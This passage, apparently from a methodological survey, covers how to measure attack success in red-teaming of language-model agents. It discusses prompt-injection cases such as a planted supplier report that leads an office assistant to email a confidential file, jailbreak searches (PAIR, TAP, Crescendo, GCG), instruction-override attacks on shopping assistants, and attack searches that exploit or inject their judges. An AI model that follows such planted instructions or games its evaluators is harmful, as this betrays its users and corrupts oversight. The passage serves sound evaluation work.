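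The report should separate first encounters from later ones. In the example with 40 tools, it would give 50% on 40 first encounters, 70% on 160 later cases and 66% overall. The 50% is the relevant figure for new tools, but it is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 65% even if the 40 outcomes are independent. The team can make it more precise by running the test five times and starting each tool with a different one of its five cases each time, so that every case is a first encounter once. This takes 1,000 victim runs, and the team has to reset the memory to its starting state before each pass. Precision improves less than fivefold because there are still only 40 tools.

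Otherwise the team should draw the orders at random and report the average and the spread. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* did this with five orders. A team comparing two attackers should run both through the same orders, so that neither benefits from an easier start.

Results from other test tools may help the attacker even on first encounters, so these don't show what it could do with a frozen memory. To measure that, the team can run a second copy of the attacker whose memory stays as it was at the start. With one attempt per case, the two copies need 400 victim runs for one pass through the 200 cases. The difference between their scores is the value of the results carried over, and the frozen copy's score is the one that supports a claim about new tools. For RedCodeAgent, the run without memory serves as the frozen copy, since its memory starts empty. AutoRedTeamer would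 need a copy that keeps its figures from before the test and adds nothing during it.

### Resetting the victim

The victim can carry things from one case to the next too. Suppose a planted report persuades the office assistant to email the confidential file, and the team starts the next case without restoring the mailbox. A judge that checks whether the mailbox contains a message to the outside address will find the old one and record another success. If the true success rate is 10% on every case and the team never clears the mailbox, case $t$ counts as a success whenever at least one of the first $t$ attacks worked. Over 200 cases, the expected ASR is

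$$1-\frac{1}{200}\sum_{t=1}^{200}0.9^{t}\approx 95.5\%.$$

The attacker has learned nothing here, so this is not strictly outcome leakage, but the score is just as wrong. The error can also go in the other direction. RedCodeAgent's cases include requests for a coding agent to delete sensitive files and requests for it to read them. If an earlier case deleted a file that a later read attack needs, that attack fails for a reason unrelated to the agent's security. A check that a file is gone could also credit an attack with a deletion from an earlier case. Guo and colleagues run the victim's code in a Docker container, an isolated environment that a team can rebuild from a fixed image before every case.

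A full reset covers several parts of the victim:

- *Long-term memory.* An assistant that has saved a note such as "the user approved this address" may comply more readily next time.
- *Files and messages.* The report planted in case 12 must be gone before case 13, or the assistant may retrieve both.
- *Search indexes.* An index can go on returning text from a document after someone has deleted the document itself.
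- *Response caches.* A cache that returns saved answers to similar requests may give the answer from an earlier case without running the model at all.
- *Accounts.* A provider may restrict an account after detecting attacks, which would make later cases look safer than earlier ones.

Some attacks are designed to plant something in the victim's long-term memory that takes effect in a later session. Resetting the victim between those sessions would remove what the team wants to measure. The team should therefore treat the whole sequence of sessions as one test case, and reset everything between sequences but not within them.

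When the attacker is frozen, the team can check the reset by running the cases in two or three shuffled orders and comparing the success rates of the early and late cases. If neither the attacker nor the victim carries anything over, a case should have the same chance of success wherever it appears in the order. A consistent rise or fall that is too large to be chance means that something has survived between cases or that the victim changed during the test, for instance because its provider updated the model. The team can also run an ordinary user task with no attack immediately after a successful attack and compare the log with one from a fresh system. If the log mentions a document, address or file from the attack, the reset missed something.

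## Choosing among attacks by their results

A team that runs several finished attacks and reports only the best one can publish a score that is too high, even if it split its cases correctly, froze the attacker's memory and reset the victim after every case. The size of the error depends mainly on how many attacks were compared and how many cases each one was run on.

### The best of several equally good attacks

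Suppose a team has $k$ attacks with the same true success rate $p$ and runs each of them on $n$ cases. Let $F(s)$ be the probability that an attack succeeds on at most $s$ cases. The best attack has at most $s$ successes only if all $k$ attacks do, and if their results are independent, the probability of this is $F(s)^k$. The winner's expected score is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{winner's score}]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\bigl[1-F(s)^k\bigr]\;\approx\;p+c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

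where $c_k$ is the expected value of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.85 for three attacks, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. If every attack has a true success rate of 50%, the winner is expected to show:

| Attacks compared | 60 cases | 200 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.5% | 53.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 54.1% | 51.8% |
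| 10 | 59.9% | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| 20 | 62.1% | 56.6% | 53.0% |

The error is much larger on very small sets. With three attacks and only five cases, the exact formula gives about 68%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) note in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that it is worst when many candidates are close together. If one attack is clearly better than the others, it wins on merit and its score is nearly right.

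The table makes two independence assumptions. The first is that the attacks' scores are independent of one another. In practice, all the attacks usually run on the same cases, so an easy set of cases raises all the scores together. If each pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For five attacks on 200 cases and a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 4.1 points to 2.9.

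The second assumption is that cases are independent, and violating it usually makes the error larger. If 60 cases come from only three families of attack goals, as on OpenClaw-IPI, they may carry only as much information as a dozen independent cases. The best of five attacks could then score about 67%, if different attacks suit different families.

As with leaked results, these errors matter most when they affect only one side of a comparison. A team that tries five versions of its own attack on 200 test cases, reports the best, and runs a competing attack once can expect a lead of about four points even if the two attacks are equally good. SAVOR's narrowest lead over its strongest competitor was 2.5 points. If the team also picks the best of five versions of the competing attack, the two errors roughly cancel, although both published scores are still too high.

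### The best attempt on each case

A different kind of maximum appears when an attacker tries several times on each case and the evaluator counts the case as a success if any attempt works. If each try succeeds 30% of the time and the tries are independent, five tries succeed on

$$1-(1-0.3)^5\approx 83\%$$

of the cases. This figure is not inflated. It is the true success rate of an attacker who really does get five tries.

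An attack that succeeds on 30% of single tries will succeed within five tries on between 30% and 83% of cases. The rate stays at 30% if the attack always works on the same cases and never on the rest, and it reaches 83% if each try independently has a 30% chance in every case. In CAISI's trials, 25 tries raised the average success rate from 57% to only 80%. If every try had independently had a 57% chance, the rate would have reached almost 100%, so some of CAISI's injection tasks must have been much harder than others.

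There is a good argument for taking the maximum on each case when the question is how badly a defence can fail. Goodfellow (2018) made it about image classifiers in *New CleverHans Feature*, arguing that a real attacker can use different attacks on different images. Papers on defences often listed the error rate under each of several attacks and took the highest as the worst case. He instead proposed *attack bundling*, which means running every attack on every case, keeping the most successful one for each case, and only then averaging.

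His extreme example has $n$ cases and $n$ attacks, where attack 1 works only on case 1, attack 2 only on case 2, and so on. Each attack has a success rate of $1/n$, so the highest rate is also $1/n$ and approaches zero as $n$ grows, but an attacker with access to all the attacks succeeds on every case. Any test with a finite set of attacks can only give a lower bound on the worst-case error, because a failed attack does not rule out a better one. Taking the maximum for each case always gives a bound at least as close to the true worst-case error as the highest single-attack rate.

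The gap is usually much smaller than in this example. When Goodfellow bundled a low-compute attack, a high-compute attack and random noise against a classifier of handwritten digits, the bundle was only slightly stronger than the high-compute attack alone.

The per-case maximum misleads when the attacker could not have made the choice. Goodfellow describes several such situations:

- The attacker may be unable to see which attack worked.
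- The service may ban an account that appears to be trying one attack after another.
- The attacker may have a perfect copy of the model but not know the starting input in advance, and so have no time to try many attacks on it.
- The victim may respond randomly, so that the attack that worked in the trial fails when the attacker uses it for real.

An attacker who plants a single supplier's report for the office assistant is often in the first and third situations, but the bundled score applies to an online attacker.

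The fourth situation affects nearly every language-model agent. Suppose a search tries 20 texts on each document, and each text has a 10% chance of working each time the assistant reads it. At least one text will work on about 88% of the documents. If the team saves those winning texts and runs each one again, only about 10% will work, which amounts to success on about 9% of all the documents. The winning texts were no better than the others, and the search only picked out the occasions when the assistant happened to comply. For victims whose responses vary randomly, Goodfellow recommends running each candidate several times and choosing the one with the best average.

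### Running a successful attack again

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of Qualcomm studied whether jailbreaks succeed repeatedly. They ran four published jailbreak methods (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) with five random seeds each against five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Two versions of Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or harmful, acted as judges. A jailbreak counted as consistent only if the judge returned a verdict of harmful $k$ times in a row.

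Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The ASR fell most for Best-of-N against the 70-billion-parameter model. PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks stayed in the same order, with PAIR first, then TAP, then Best-of-N.

The ASR fell because the judge labelled borderline responses differently from one call to the next. When the team removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, the ASR was the same for one verdict as for ten. The fall therefore gives little information about how often the victim would comply again if the attack were repeated.

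Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row is also very strict. A prompt that gets a harmful verdict 98% of the time passes only 82% of the time. Monteuuis and colleagues describe the usual single verdict as inflated, but it measures success on one try rather than on every try. If an attack works 30% of the time on every case, its success rate with a single try is 30%, and only this rate estimates what happens when an attacker plants one document. The rate is 83% if any of five independent tries counts and 0.2% if all five must succeed.

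Their results on the search itself are more useful for choosing attacks. The usual search accepts a prompt after one harmful verdict, so it accepts many prompts that succeeded by luck. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row, the share of prompts that later passed ten further verdicts rose by 12 to 30 points. The stricter rule removes most of the lucky prompts but requires more runs per candidate.

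The precision of all these figures is unclear because the main text refers to a set of 10 prompts, but the confidence intervals in the appendix are calculated for 1,000. With 10 prompts and five seeds, the 95% interval around PAIR's 80% would run from about 67% to 89%, even if all 50 results were independent.

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) generated 384 attacks on an application built on GPT-4o and ran each one 50 times, for 19,200 runs in total. Many attacks almost never worked, while a smaller group worked fairly often. Repeating each attack makes it possible to distinguish one that works half the time from one that succeeded once by luck. It does not correct the overall ASR if nobody has selected the attacks, because the average over all the runs estimates the same quantity as a single try per attack.

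Once a search has selected an attack, the team can remove the effect of lucky responses by discarding the run in which the search found the attack, running the attack again at least once on the same case, and reporting the average over the new runs. The attack is still fitted to the cases used in the search, so this average is not a success rate on unseen cases.

### Using the same validation cases repeatedly

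Choosing an attack by its results on the validation cases avoids biasing its test score, but it may not find the best attack. When the validation set is small, a weaker attack often scores highest, and a search that reuses the same set many times can overfit to it.

SAVOR's 200 validation cases on Agent Security Bench cover 19 types of situation. If the cases are evenly spread, each choice among its three candidates uses about ten of them. A type with a single validation tool would have only five. If all three candidates had a true success rate of 50%, the one that did best on ten cases would score about 63% on average.

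Ten cases are also a weak basis for choosing between attacks. If one candidate has a true success rate of 60% and another 50%, the better one wins only about two times in three, assuming independent results and ties broken by a coin toss. With 200 cases, it would win about 98% of the time.

An ablation on DeepSeek-V4-Flash under the Delimiter defence suggests that choosing the kind of guidance for each situation added little over using the best single kind throughout. Full SAVOR, which makes this choice, scored 84.5% on Agent Security Bench and 81.7% on OpenClaw-IPI. Guidance that combined lessons from successes and failures scored 79.0% and 81.7%, so it matched full SAVOR on OpenClaw-IPI. On Agent Security Bench, the best single kind was guidance from failures alone, which full SAVOR beat by one point, or two of 200 cases. Hou and colleagues conclude that choosing per situation is useful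 because it avoids a poor kind of guidance, since no single kind was best on both benchmarks. This is fair, because someone who picks the best kind after seeing these figures is choosing on the test cases.

In *RedEvoAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the validation cases differently. Their attacker follows a short written guide on which attack tools to use and in what order. In each round, a language model rewrites the guide, and the new version replaces the old one only if it scores strictly higher on the validation cases. They call this rule a ratchet. The guide starts out empty, and the process runs for up to four rounds.

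| | SAVOR | RedEvoAgent |
|---|---|---|
| What competes | Three candidates for each type of situation | Each new version against the current best |
| Validation cases | 200 on Agent Security Bench and 60 on OpenClaw-IPI, divided among the types | 40 on Agent Security Bench and 20 on AgentHarm, all used for every decision |
| What later rewriting receives | Normally only the winning text | Rejected versions and their validation scores, until the next acceptance |
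| Test cases | 200 and 60 | 280 and 148 |
| Attacker in the test | Frozen, with one attempt | Online, with up to 20 steps per case |

The third row shows the important difference. Zhang and colleagues write that the model that rewrites the guidance reads only training evidence, and that validation scores are used to choose between versions. But their published algorithm also gives that model the rejected versions and their validation scores, so that it can avoid repeating failed changes. Validation results therefore affect how later versions are written as well as which one is chosen. The extra information is small, at most a few scores, but in this sense RedEvoAgent's validation cases are partly training cases. Its test cases remain separate.

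The ratchet usually worked. In three of the four settings where Zhang and colleagues plotted its progress, the accepted versions raised the test score or brought it close to the maximum. The exception was AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, with the model MiniMax-M2.5 as the victim. Scores on AgentHarm are averages of graded checks, from 0 to 100:

| Version | Validation score (20 cases) | Test score (148 cases) |
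|---|---|---|
| Accepted in round 2 | 18.5 | 28.8 |
| Accepted in round 4 | 28.1 | 20.8 |

The validation score rose by 9.6 points while the test score fell by 8.0. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the later version had moved from trying many tools to using two repeatedly, which suited the validation cases but generalised less well. They propose a more varied validation set.

Chance is also a plausible explanation. The standard error of a score could be as high as 9 or 10 points with 20 cases, compared with 3 or 4 points with 148. The validation score was ten points below the test score for the first version and seven above it for the second. AgentHarm has 52 basic behaviours with four variants each, and the sizes of all three sets are multiples of four. If the team kept variants together, guidance was selected using only five behaviours in the validation set, then tested on 37 others.

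In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who consults held-out data many more than four times. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Because the labels were random, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept attributes that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%.

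Each of those checks looks like good practice because it discards attributes that held-out data do not support. A team can likewise overfit to its validation cases by keeping each sentence of attack guidance that raises the validation score. After hundreds of such decisions, the guidance may fit the validation cases nearly as closely as the training cases.

### Choices that researchers make by hand

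Dwork and colleagues list several ordinary ways of reusing held-out data, including tuning settings, checking when to stop, and making decisions during the analysis. In attack research, teams probably reuse it most often to choose a checkpoint (the saved state of an attacker after a given amount of training), word the attacker's prompts, and decide when to stop.

RedEvoAgent shows how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. Zhang and colleagues report 20.8 for the case above, below the 22.6 of a competing method called MAJIC, because their rule selects the last accepted version. If they had used the test scores to choose round 2, they could have reported 28.8 and clearly beaten MAJIC. A reader who saw only that score could not have detected the change, so they deserve credit for keeping to the rule. SAVOR's reported round raises a similar question.

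The same problem arises when choosing among prompts. To improve their attack generator, Freenor and colleagues had a language model write ten additions to the generator's prompt and kept the one whose attacks had the highest average ASR. They compared this with a simpler method that also kept the best of ten, so neither method had an unfair advantage. But if the published results for a winner come from the same runs that selected it, they are somewhat too high. The team could check this by running a new set of attacks generated from the winning prompt.

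Deciding when to stop training is also a choice among results. A team that keeps training until the test score looks good has compared every round on the test cases, even if it records only the last one.

These choices multiply, so three prompts, two temperature settings and four checkpoints make 24 possible attacks. If every attack had a true success rate of 50% and independent results on 200 test cases, the best would score about 57%. Checkpoints from the same run tend to succeed on the same cases, so the actual excess over 50% would be smaller. Readers can't estimate that excess if a paper describes only the best attack, because the formula needs the number of attacks compared.

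### Remedies and what they cost

**Fresh test cases.** The most reliable way to remove selection bias is to choose an attack on the validation cases, then report its score, whatever it is, on test cases that played no part in the choice. This works however many attacks were compared, and ordinary confidence intervals are valid as long as they account for related cases. Comparing five attacks on 200 validation cases takes 1,000 victim runs, and testing the chosen attack on 200 fresh cases adds 200 more.

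Producing the test cases is often the larger burden, since they need new tools or goals if those are the held-out unit. Taking them from a fixed pool leaves fewer cases for validation, which makes the choice of attack less reliable. Once a team acts on the test result, for example by changing the attack after a poor score, the cases are no longer fresh and the test set has become a validation set.

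**The Ladder.** Sometimes a team, or a public competition, has to use the same hidden cases for many submissions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a way to limit what each submission reveals. Adapted to attacks, where a higher score is better, it works as follows:

1. Set a minimum improvement, such as five points.
2. Score each new attack on the hidden cases, without showing the result to its developers.
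3. If it beats the best released score by more than the minimum, release the new score, rounded to a multiple of that minimum.
4. Otherwise, repeat the old best score.

The developers do not learn how far a failed submission fell short, so they cannot exploit small differences. For $k$ submissions and $n$ independent cases, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score is, with high probability, at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, even if each submission depends on all the earlier answers. They also prove that no method can do better than the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. A leaderboard that releases every score precisely can have an error on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, which grows much faster with the number of submissions than either bound.

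On small benchmarks, this guarantee is too weak to use as a margin of error. For five submissions, 200 cases and a ten-point minimum, the published formula allows an error of about 51 points at 95% confidence. The Ladder may still help in practice. Blum and Hardt simulated a participant who submits random guesses to a leaderboard scored on 4,000 labels, then combines the guesses that do well. An ordinary leaderboard soon became badly wrong, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce.

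They also recomputed the rankings of a real competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. The rankings barely changed, which shows that the method does little harm to an honest contest. But there had been little overfitting in that competition, so the test could not show much benefit.

In both experiments, Blum and Hardt used a version that sets the minimum improvement automatically. A new submission must beat the old one by more than one standard error of the difference between them, calculated case by case. They call this test mainly heuristic because it doesn't account for the number of comparisons or how earlier answers shape later submissions.

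RedEvoAgent's ratchet resembles a Ladder with no minimum improvement, except that it passes rejected scores to later revisions, while the Ladder would withhold them. Under the automatic rule, the 9.6-point gain in round 4 would have counted only if the case-by-case differences had a standard deviation below about 0.43 on AgentHarm's 0-to-1 scale.

**The reusable holdout.** Dwork and colleagues take a different approach, in which the held-out data mostly confirm what the training data already show. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, handles each candidate in this way:

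1. Compute its average score on the training cases and on the held-out cases.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, return the training score.
3. If they differ by more, return the held-out score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

If a candidate generalises, the developers learn from Thresholdout only that its training score was about right. So the number of candidates they can test grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, provided few candidates overfit. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% score.

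That simulation used 10,000 held-out examples and less noise than the proof requires. With five candidates, a budget of one, and a margin of ten points at 95% confidence, the explicit formula in the proof requires about 920,000 independent held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these values to be applied directly, but they show why a team with 200 cases cannot rely on the guarantee. The noise also makes each released score less precise.

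Their second algorithm, SparseValidate, is more practical for small sets. It answers only yes or no to questions such as "does this attack succeed on at least 130 of the 200 cases?" and stops after a fixed number of yeses. If the team stops after the first yes, the chance of a false yes on the fifth question is at most six times what it would be for a single question on fresh cases. The team can allow for this by setting a stricter standard before it asks any questions. The answers don't include a success rate, so the team has to estimate that on other cases.

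**Corrections for the winner's curse.** A team that has already compared several attacks on its only test set can still publish a valid confidence interval. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction. With $m$ attacks, the team computes an interval for each at a confidence level of $1-0.05/m$ instead of 95%, then reports the winner's interval. This interval covers the winner's true success rate at least 95% of the time, even if the attacks' results are not independent.

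Suppose the best of five attacks succeeds on 108 of 200 cases, or 54%. The ordinary 95% interval runs from about 47% to 61%, and the corrected interval from about 45% to 63%. The correction needs no further victim runs, but it leaves the 54% unchanged, so the interval has to appear wherever the figure does. Running the chosen attack on 200 fresh cases would give the team an unbiased estimate and an interval about as narrow as the ordinary one.

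Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction improves on Bonferroni by concentrating on the attacks that had a realistic chance of winning. When the winner is far ahead, the interval narrows towards the ordinary one. The correction doesn't require knowing how the attacks' errors depend on one another. It takes more computation than Bonferroni, and improves on it only slightly when all the attacks have similar results.

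The alternatives they review have larger drawbacks. Methods that condition on which candidate won often give very wide intervals when the competition is close. A hybrid method gives narrower intervals, but it requires normally distributed errors with variances and correlations that the team knows or can estimate. It also doesn't match the ordinary interval when there is an obvious winner.

All these corrections require the full list of attacks the team tried, including abandoned prompts and checkpoints. They are valid only if that list did not depend on the test results. If the team wrote its fourth attack after seeing how the first three did on the test cases, correcting for four attacks is not enough, because different results would have led to a different fourth attack. In that case, the team needs new test cases.

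## Scoring success independently of the search

Fresh test cases and corrected intervals deal with lucky results, but they don't correct wrong outcome labels. Judges make mistakes, and an attack search can exploit those mistakes. If the same judge guides the search and scores the final attacks, the ASR can rise with no increase in real harm, even on cases the attacker has never seen.

### How a search learns the judge's mistakes

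Suppose the judge in the office test is a language model that reads the assistant's final message. It sometimes records a success when the assistant claims to have sent the file but no email left the mailbox. The search keeps whatever the judge accepts, so over many rounds it will drift towards attacks that produce this false claim. The generator doesn't need access to the judge's code or instructions, because the verdicts alone are enough to guide it. Rerunning the winning attack doesn't expose the problem, since the same judge will probably make the same mistake.

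A lenient judge inflates the score even if the search learns nothing from one try to the next. Let $p$ be the chance that a try really works. As before, the judge recognises a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of failures, so it accepts a try with probability $a=tp+f(1-p)$. If the search makes up to $K$ independent tries and stops at the first one the judge accepts,

$$\text{reported ASR}=1-(1-a)^K,\qquad \text{real success rate}=\frac{tp}{a}\,\bigl[1-(1-a)^K\bigr].$$

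The table uses invented values. Each try really works 5% of the time, and both judges recognise every real success.

| | Judge with no errors | Judge that accepts 10% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reported ASR, one try | 5% | 14.5% |
| Reported ASR, up to ten tries | 40% | 79% |
| Real success rate, up to ten tries | 40% | 27% |

With one try, the judge's errors add 9.5 points to the reported attack success rate (ASR). With ten tries, the reported ASR is 52 points above the real rate, because every failed try is another chance for a wrong verdict. The errors also lower the real rate over ten tries from 40% to 27%, since the search often stops at a false success when a later try would have worked.

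A frozen test does not remove this error if the same judge scores it. An attacker trained against that judge can still exploit what it learned about the judge's mistakes, even on new cases.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) acknowledge this problem in *AMT-X*, which describes an attacker that holds conversations of up to 15 turns with a victim model. A jury of three language models from different families debates each response against a checklist. The jury's scores determine the attack success rate (ASR), but the attacker also uses them to decide which approaches to drop and when to move to the next phase. Shen and colleagues therefore describe their ASR as attainable by an adversary who can see the grading rubric, and as an upper bound for one who sees only the victim's replies. They leave a separate scorer for future work, so the size of the effect is unknown.

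The same 42 attacks were run three times with identical settings. A response counts toward the "overall" attack success rate (ASR) if it passes at least one of the three critical items on the checklist. It counts toward the "full" ASR only if it passes all three, which means it is complete, real and detailed enough to act on.

| Run | Overall ASR | Full ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 66.7% |
| B | 97.6% | 69.0% |
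| C | 97.6% | 78.6% |

The full ASR averaged 71.4% and varied by 12 points, or five attacks out of 42. The breakdowns by victim and category come from run C, which had the highest full ASR, so they probably overstate the attack's success somewhat.

Even for an attacker who can see the rubric, these rates measure real harm only if the jury judges responses correctly. In a pilot on 34 responses labelled by people, the jury missed one of 20 harmful responses and wrongly judged about 36% of the other 14 to be harmful. About 79% of the responses it judged harmful really were, but with the same error rates, that share would fall to about 40% if only 20% of all responses were harmful. Shen and colleagues treat the pilot as a sanity check and recommend spot checks by people. One of the six victim models is also part of the jury, which is a further reason for outside checks.

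### The choice of evaluator changes the result

Judges can disagree substantially even when no search has adapted to them. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the rest took their criterion from earlier work or left it to the evaluator model.

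They then applied eight evaluators from these papers to identical outputs: a search for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers and four prompts for a GPT-4o judge. The outputs came from two attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 520 requests for each combination of attack and model. For one of the attacks, GCG, the first author also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand and counted 48 successes, a rate of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The evaluators' attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

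The table pools the two models for four of the evaluators, with ASRs calculated from the published counts:

| Evaluator | Labelled successes missed | Other responses accepted | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.6% |
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's ASR is within a point of the human ASR because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out. Only 13 of the 58 responses it accepted are labelled successes, so a search guided by its verdicts would mostly be rewarded for the wrong responses. Agreement on the overall ASR is therefore not enough to show that a judge is suitable for guiding a search.

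The choice of evaluator also reversed the ranking of the two models. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama-2 an ASR of 4.4% and Llama-3 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation gave them 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the models differed little according to the human labels. Most of the Llama-3 successes that the HarmBench classifier missed were misinformation. Most of the extra Llama-3 responses that OpenAI Moderation flagged were refusals, many of them to requests about bombs or other weapons.

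The measured attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the cutoff for success. With one GPT-4o prompt that rates harm from 1 to 5, ASR was 4.6% when a score of 3 counted as success but 1.3% when only a 5 did. With a judge that used a scale from 0 to 10, ASR barely changed with the cutoff because the scores clustered at the two ends.

Large differences were more robust to the choice of evaluator. All eight ranked the other attack far above GCG, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points. The human labels come from one person applying one written criterion, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth. They recommend stating the criterion, checking the evaluator on a small labelled sample, and considering more than one evaluator when comparing attacks. A team should also choose its main evaluator and cutoff before the test, since picking the most favourable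 ones afterwards is another way of choosing by results.

### What a second judge, people and execution records miss

The simplest remedy is a second judge whose verdicts never reach the search. In the invented example, suppose a second judge also accepts 10% of failures, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's. The ASR would then be 32% instead of 79%, made up of 27% real successes and about 5% false ones. If the second judge repeated half of the first judge's mistakes, the ASR would still be 53%. Two language models judging the same text may well share mistakes, so a different kind of judge is safer, such as the code that Hofer and colleagues used for their final figures.

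An attack can also manipulate the second model that judges it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports the criticism that the language-model judge in the agent benchmark OS-Harm is susceptible to the injections it scores. Keeping a judge out of the search does not protect it from instructions in the logs it reads. A second judge also cannot recover real successes that the search missed by stopping early.

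People can check a random sample of outputs without knowing which attack, defence or verdict goes with each one. The sample should include rejected outputs as well as accepted ones, because otherwise they cannot find missed successes. The main drawback is imprecision. If people check 50 accepted outputs in the invented example and confirm 17, the real success rate could be from about 18% to 38%.

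Human labelling is most useful where automated evaluators disagree. In the study by Wan and colleagues, all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 labelled successes. Llama Guard 3 missed only three successes, so the 918 responses that every evaluator rejected contain at most three. Labelling the 112 disputed responses and a sample of the rest would therefore have found most of the successes with far less work than labelling every response. But people can only judge what they can verify. The annotator could check whether code would work, but might accept a fabricated claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

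For agents, a program can check what the agent did instead of what it wrote. On OpenClaw-IPI, Hou and colleagues verify the required action, its target, the data fields it changed and the markers it left in the execution record. An attack does not count as a success if the agent only claims to have emailed a file. This removes most of the ambiguity in scoring that a search could exploit.

The rule behind such a check can be too narrow and miss an attack that reaches the goal by a different route, such as sharing a link to the confidential file instead of emailing it. It can also be so broad that it counts harmless actions as successes. Agent Security Bench counts any call to an attacker's tool as a success, although Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) note in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that several of these tools are harmless. When the harm lies in the text itself, as with misinformation,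 the execution record gives little evidence of whether the attack succeeded.

The check must also test whether the attacker's whole goal was completed. *A Survey on Agentic Security* cites work in which injections hijacked agents in up to 86% of cases, but attackers completed their goals in only 17%. Both measurements are useful, but reporting the 86% as the rate of completed attacks would overstate that rate about fivefold.

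### When the test harness helps the attack

The harness is the software that runs the victim on each case and delivers the planted text. It can inflate the measured success rate even when the judge is perfect and no labels leak.

In Agent Security Bench, the agent splits the user's task into two parts and selects tools for each. The harness then adds the attacker's tool to the selection, whether or not the agent chose it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues removed this step but still let the agent choose the attacker's tools. With GPT-4o as the victim and no defence, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Most of the original successes therefore depended on the harness adding the attacker's tool.

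SAVOR's scores on Agent Security Bench come from the harness that forces the tool in, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates success. The size of the effect on SAVOR is unknown, because the fall to 9.3% involved a different attack and victim. SAVOR's lead over other methods is probably less affected than its attack success rate, since they all used the same harness. SAVOR also scored highly on OpenClaw-IPI, where the victim selects its own tools, so it doesn't need forced tools to succeed.

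A harness can also exaggerate the damage to the user's task. In some AgentDojo cases, the planted text replaced information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed this and some overly strict checks, the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

Another common shortcut is to guarantee that the victim reads the planted text. This is fair if the user asks the assistant to summarise the supplier's report, but not if the assistant has to find the report by searching a large drive. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference using attacks that try to get a shopping assistant to recommend a particular product. In one condition, they put the altered product description directly into a fixed list of candidates. In the other, it had to pass through a search engine and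 a model that reranks the results before reaching the assistant.

On average, 79.9% of the altered descriptions survived the search. The table gives the share of 200 queries for which the assistant recommended the attacker's product, with two kinds of search engine:

| Attack | Keyword search: guaranteed | Keyword search: full system | Embedding search: guaranteed | Embedding search: full system |
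|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 41.0% | 12.0% | 46.0% | 17.5% |
| TAP | 57.0% | 39.5% | 56.5% | 41.0% |
| CORE-review | 51.5% | 46.5% | 58.5% | 47.0% |
| CORE-reason | 44.5% | 48.0% | 54.5% | 59.0% |
| Average of all seven attacks | 28.5% | 21.4% | 31.5% | 24.0% |

Three gradient-based attacks, included only in the average, never exceeded 2.5%. The bias varies widely between attacks. Instruction override lost about 29 points, while CORE-reason gained about four and moved from third place to first with both search engines. That gain is small enough to be due to chance.

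A team cannot correct for this by multiplying the success rate when the victim is guaranteed to read the text by the share of texts that survive the search. For instruction override with keyword search, that would give 50.5% of 41.0%, or about 21%, but the measured rate was 12.0%. The altered descriptions that survived also tended to rank lower. The team therefore has to run the full system or state that its ASR applies only when the victim reads the text. Yin and colleagues tested only product search and used one model, Qwen3-8B, for both reranking and recommendations, so the effects may differ in other systems.

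### A rule for crashes and unparsed attacks

Some runs end without a usable result, and a team that decides what to do with them afterwards can change the ASR. The rule should therefore be in place before the test. Every planned case stays in the denominator, and nobody reruns a case because of its outcome. The rest depends on what failed:

- **The generator returns no usable attack.** The program retries a fixed number of times without running the victim, then records a failed attack. If the program then runs a substitute text, as SAVOR's may, a success from it should not count for the generator.
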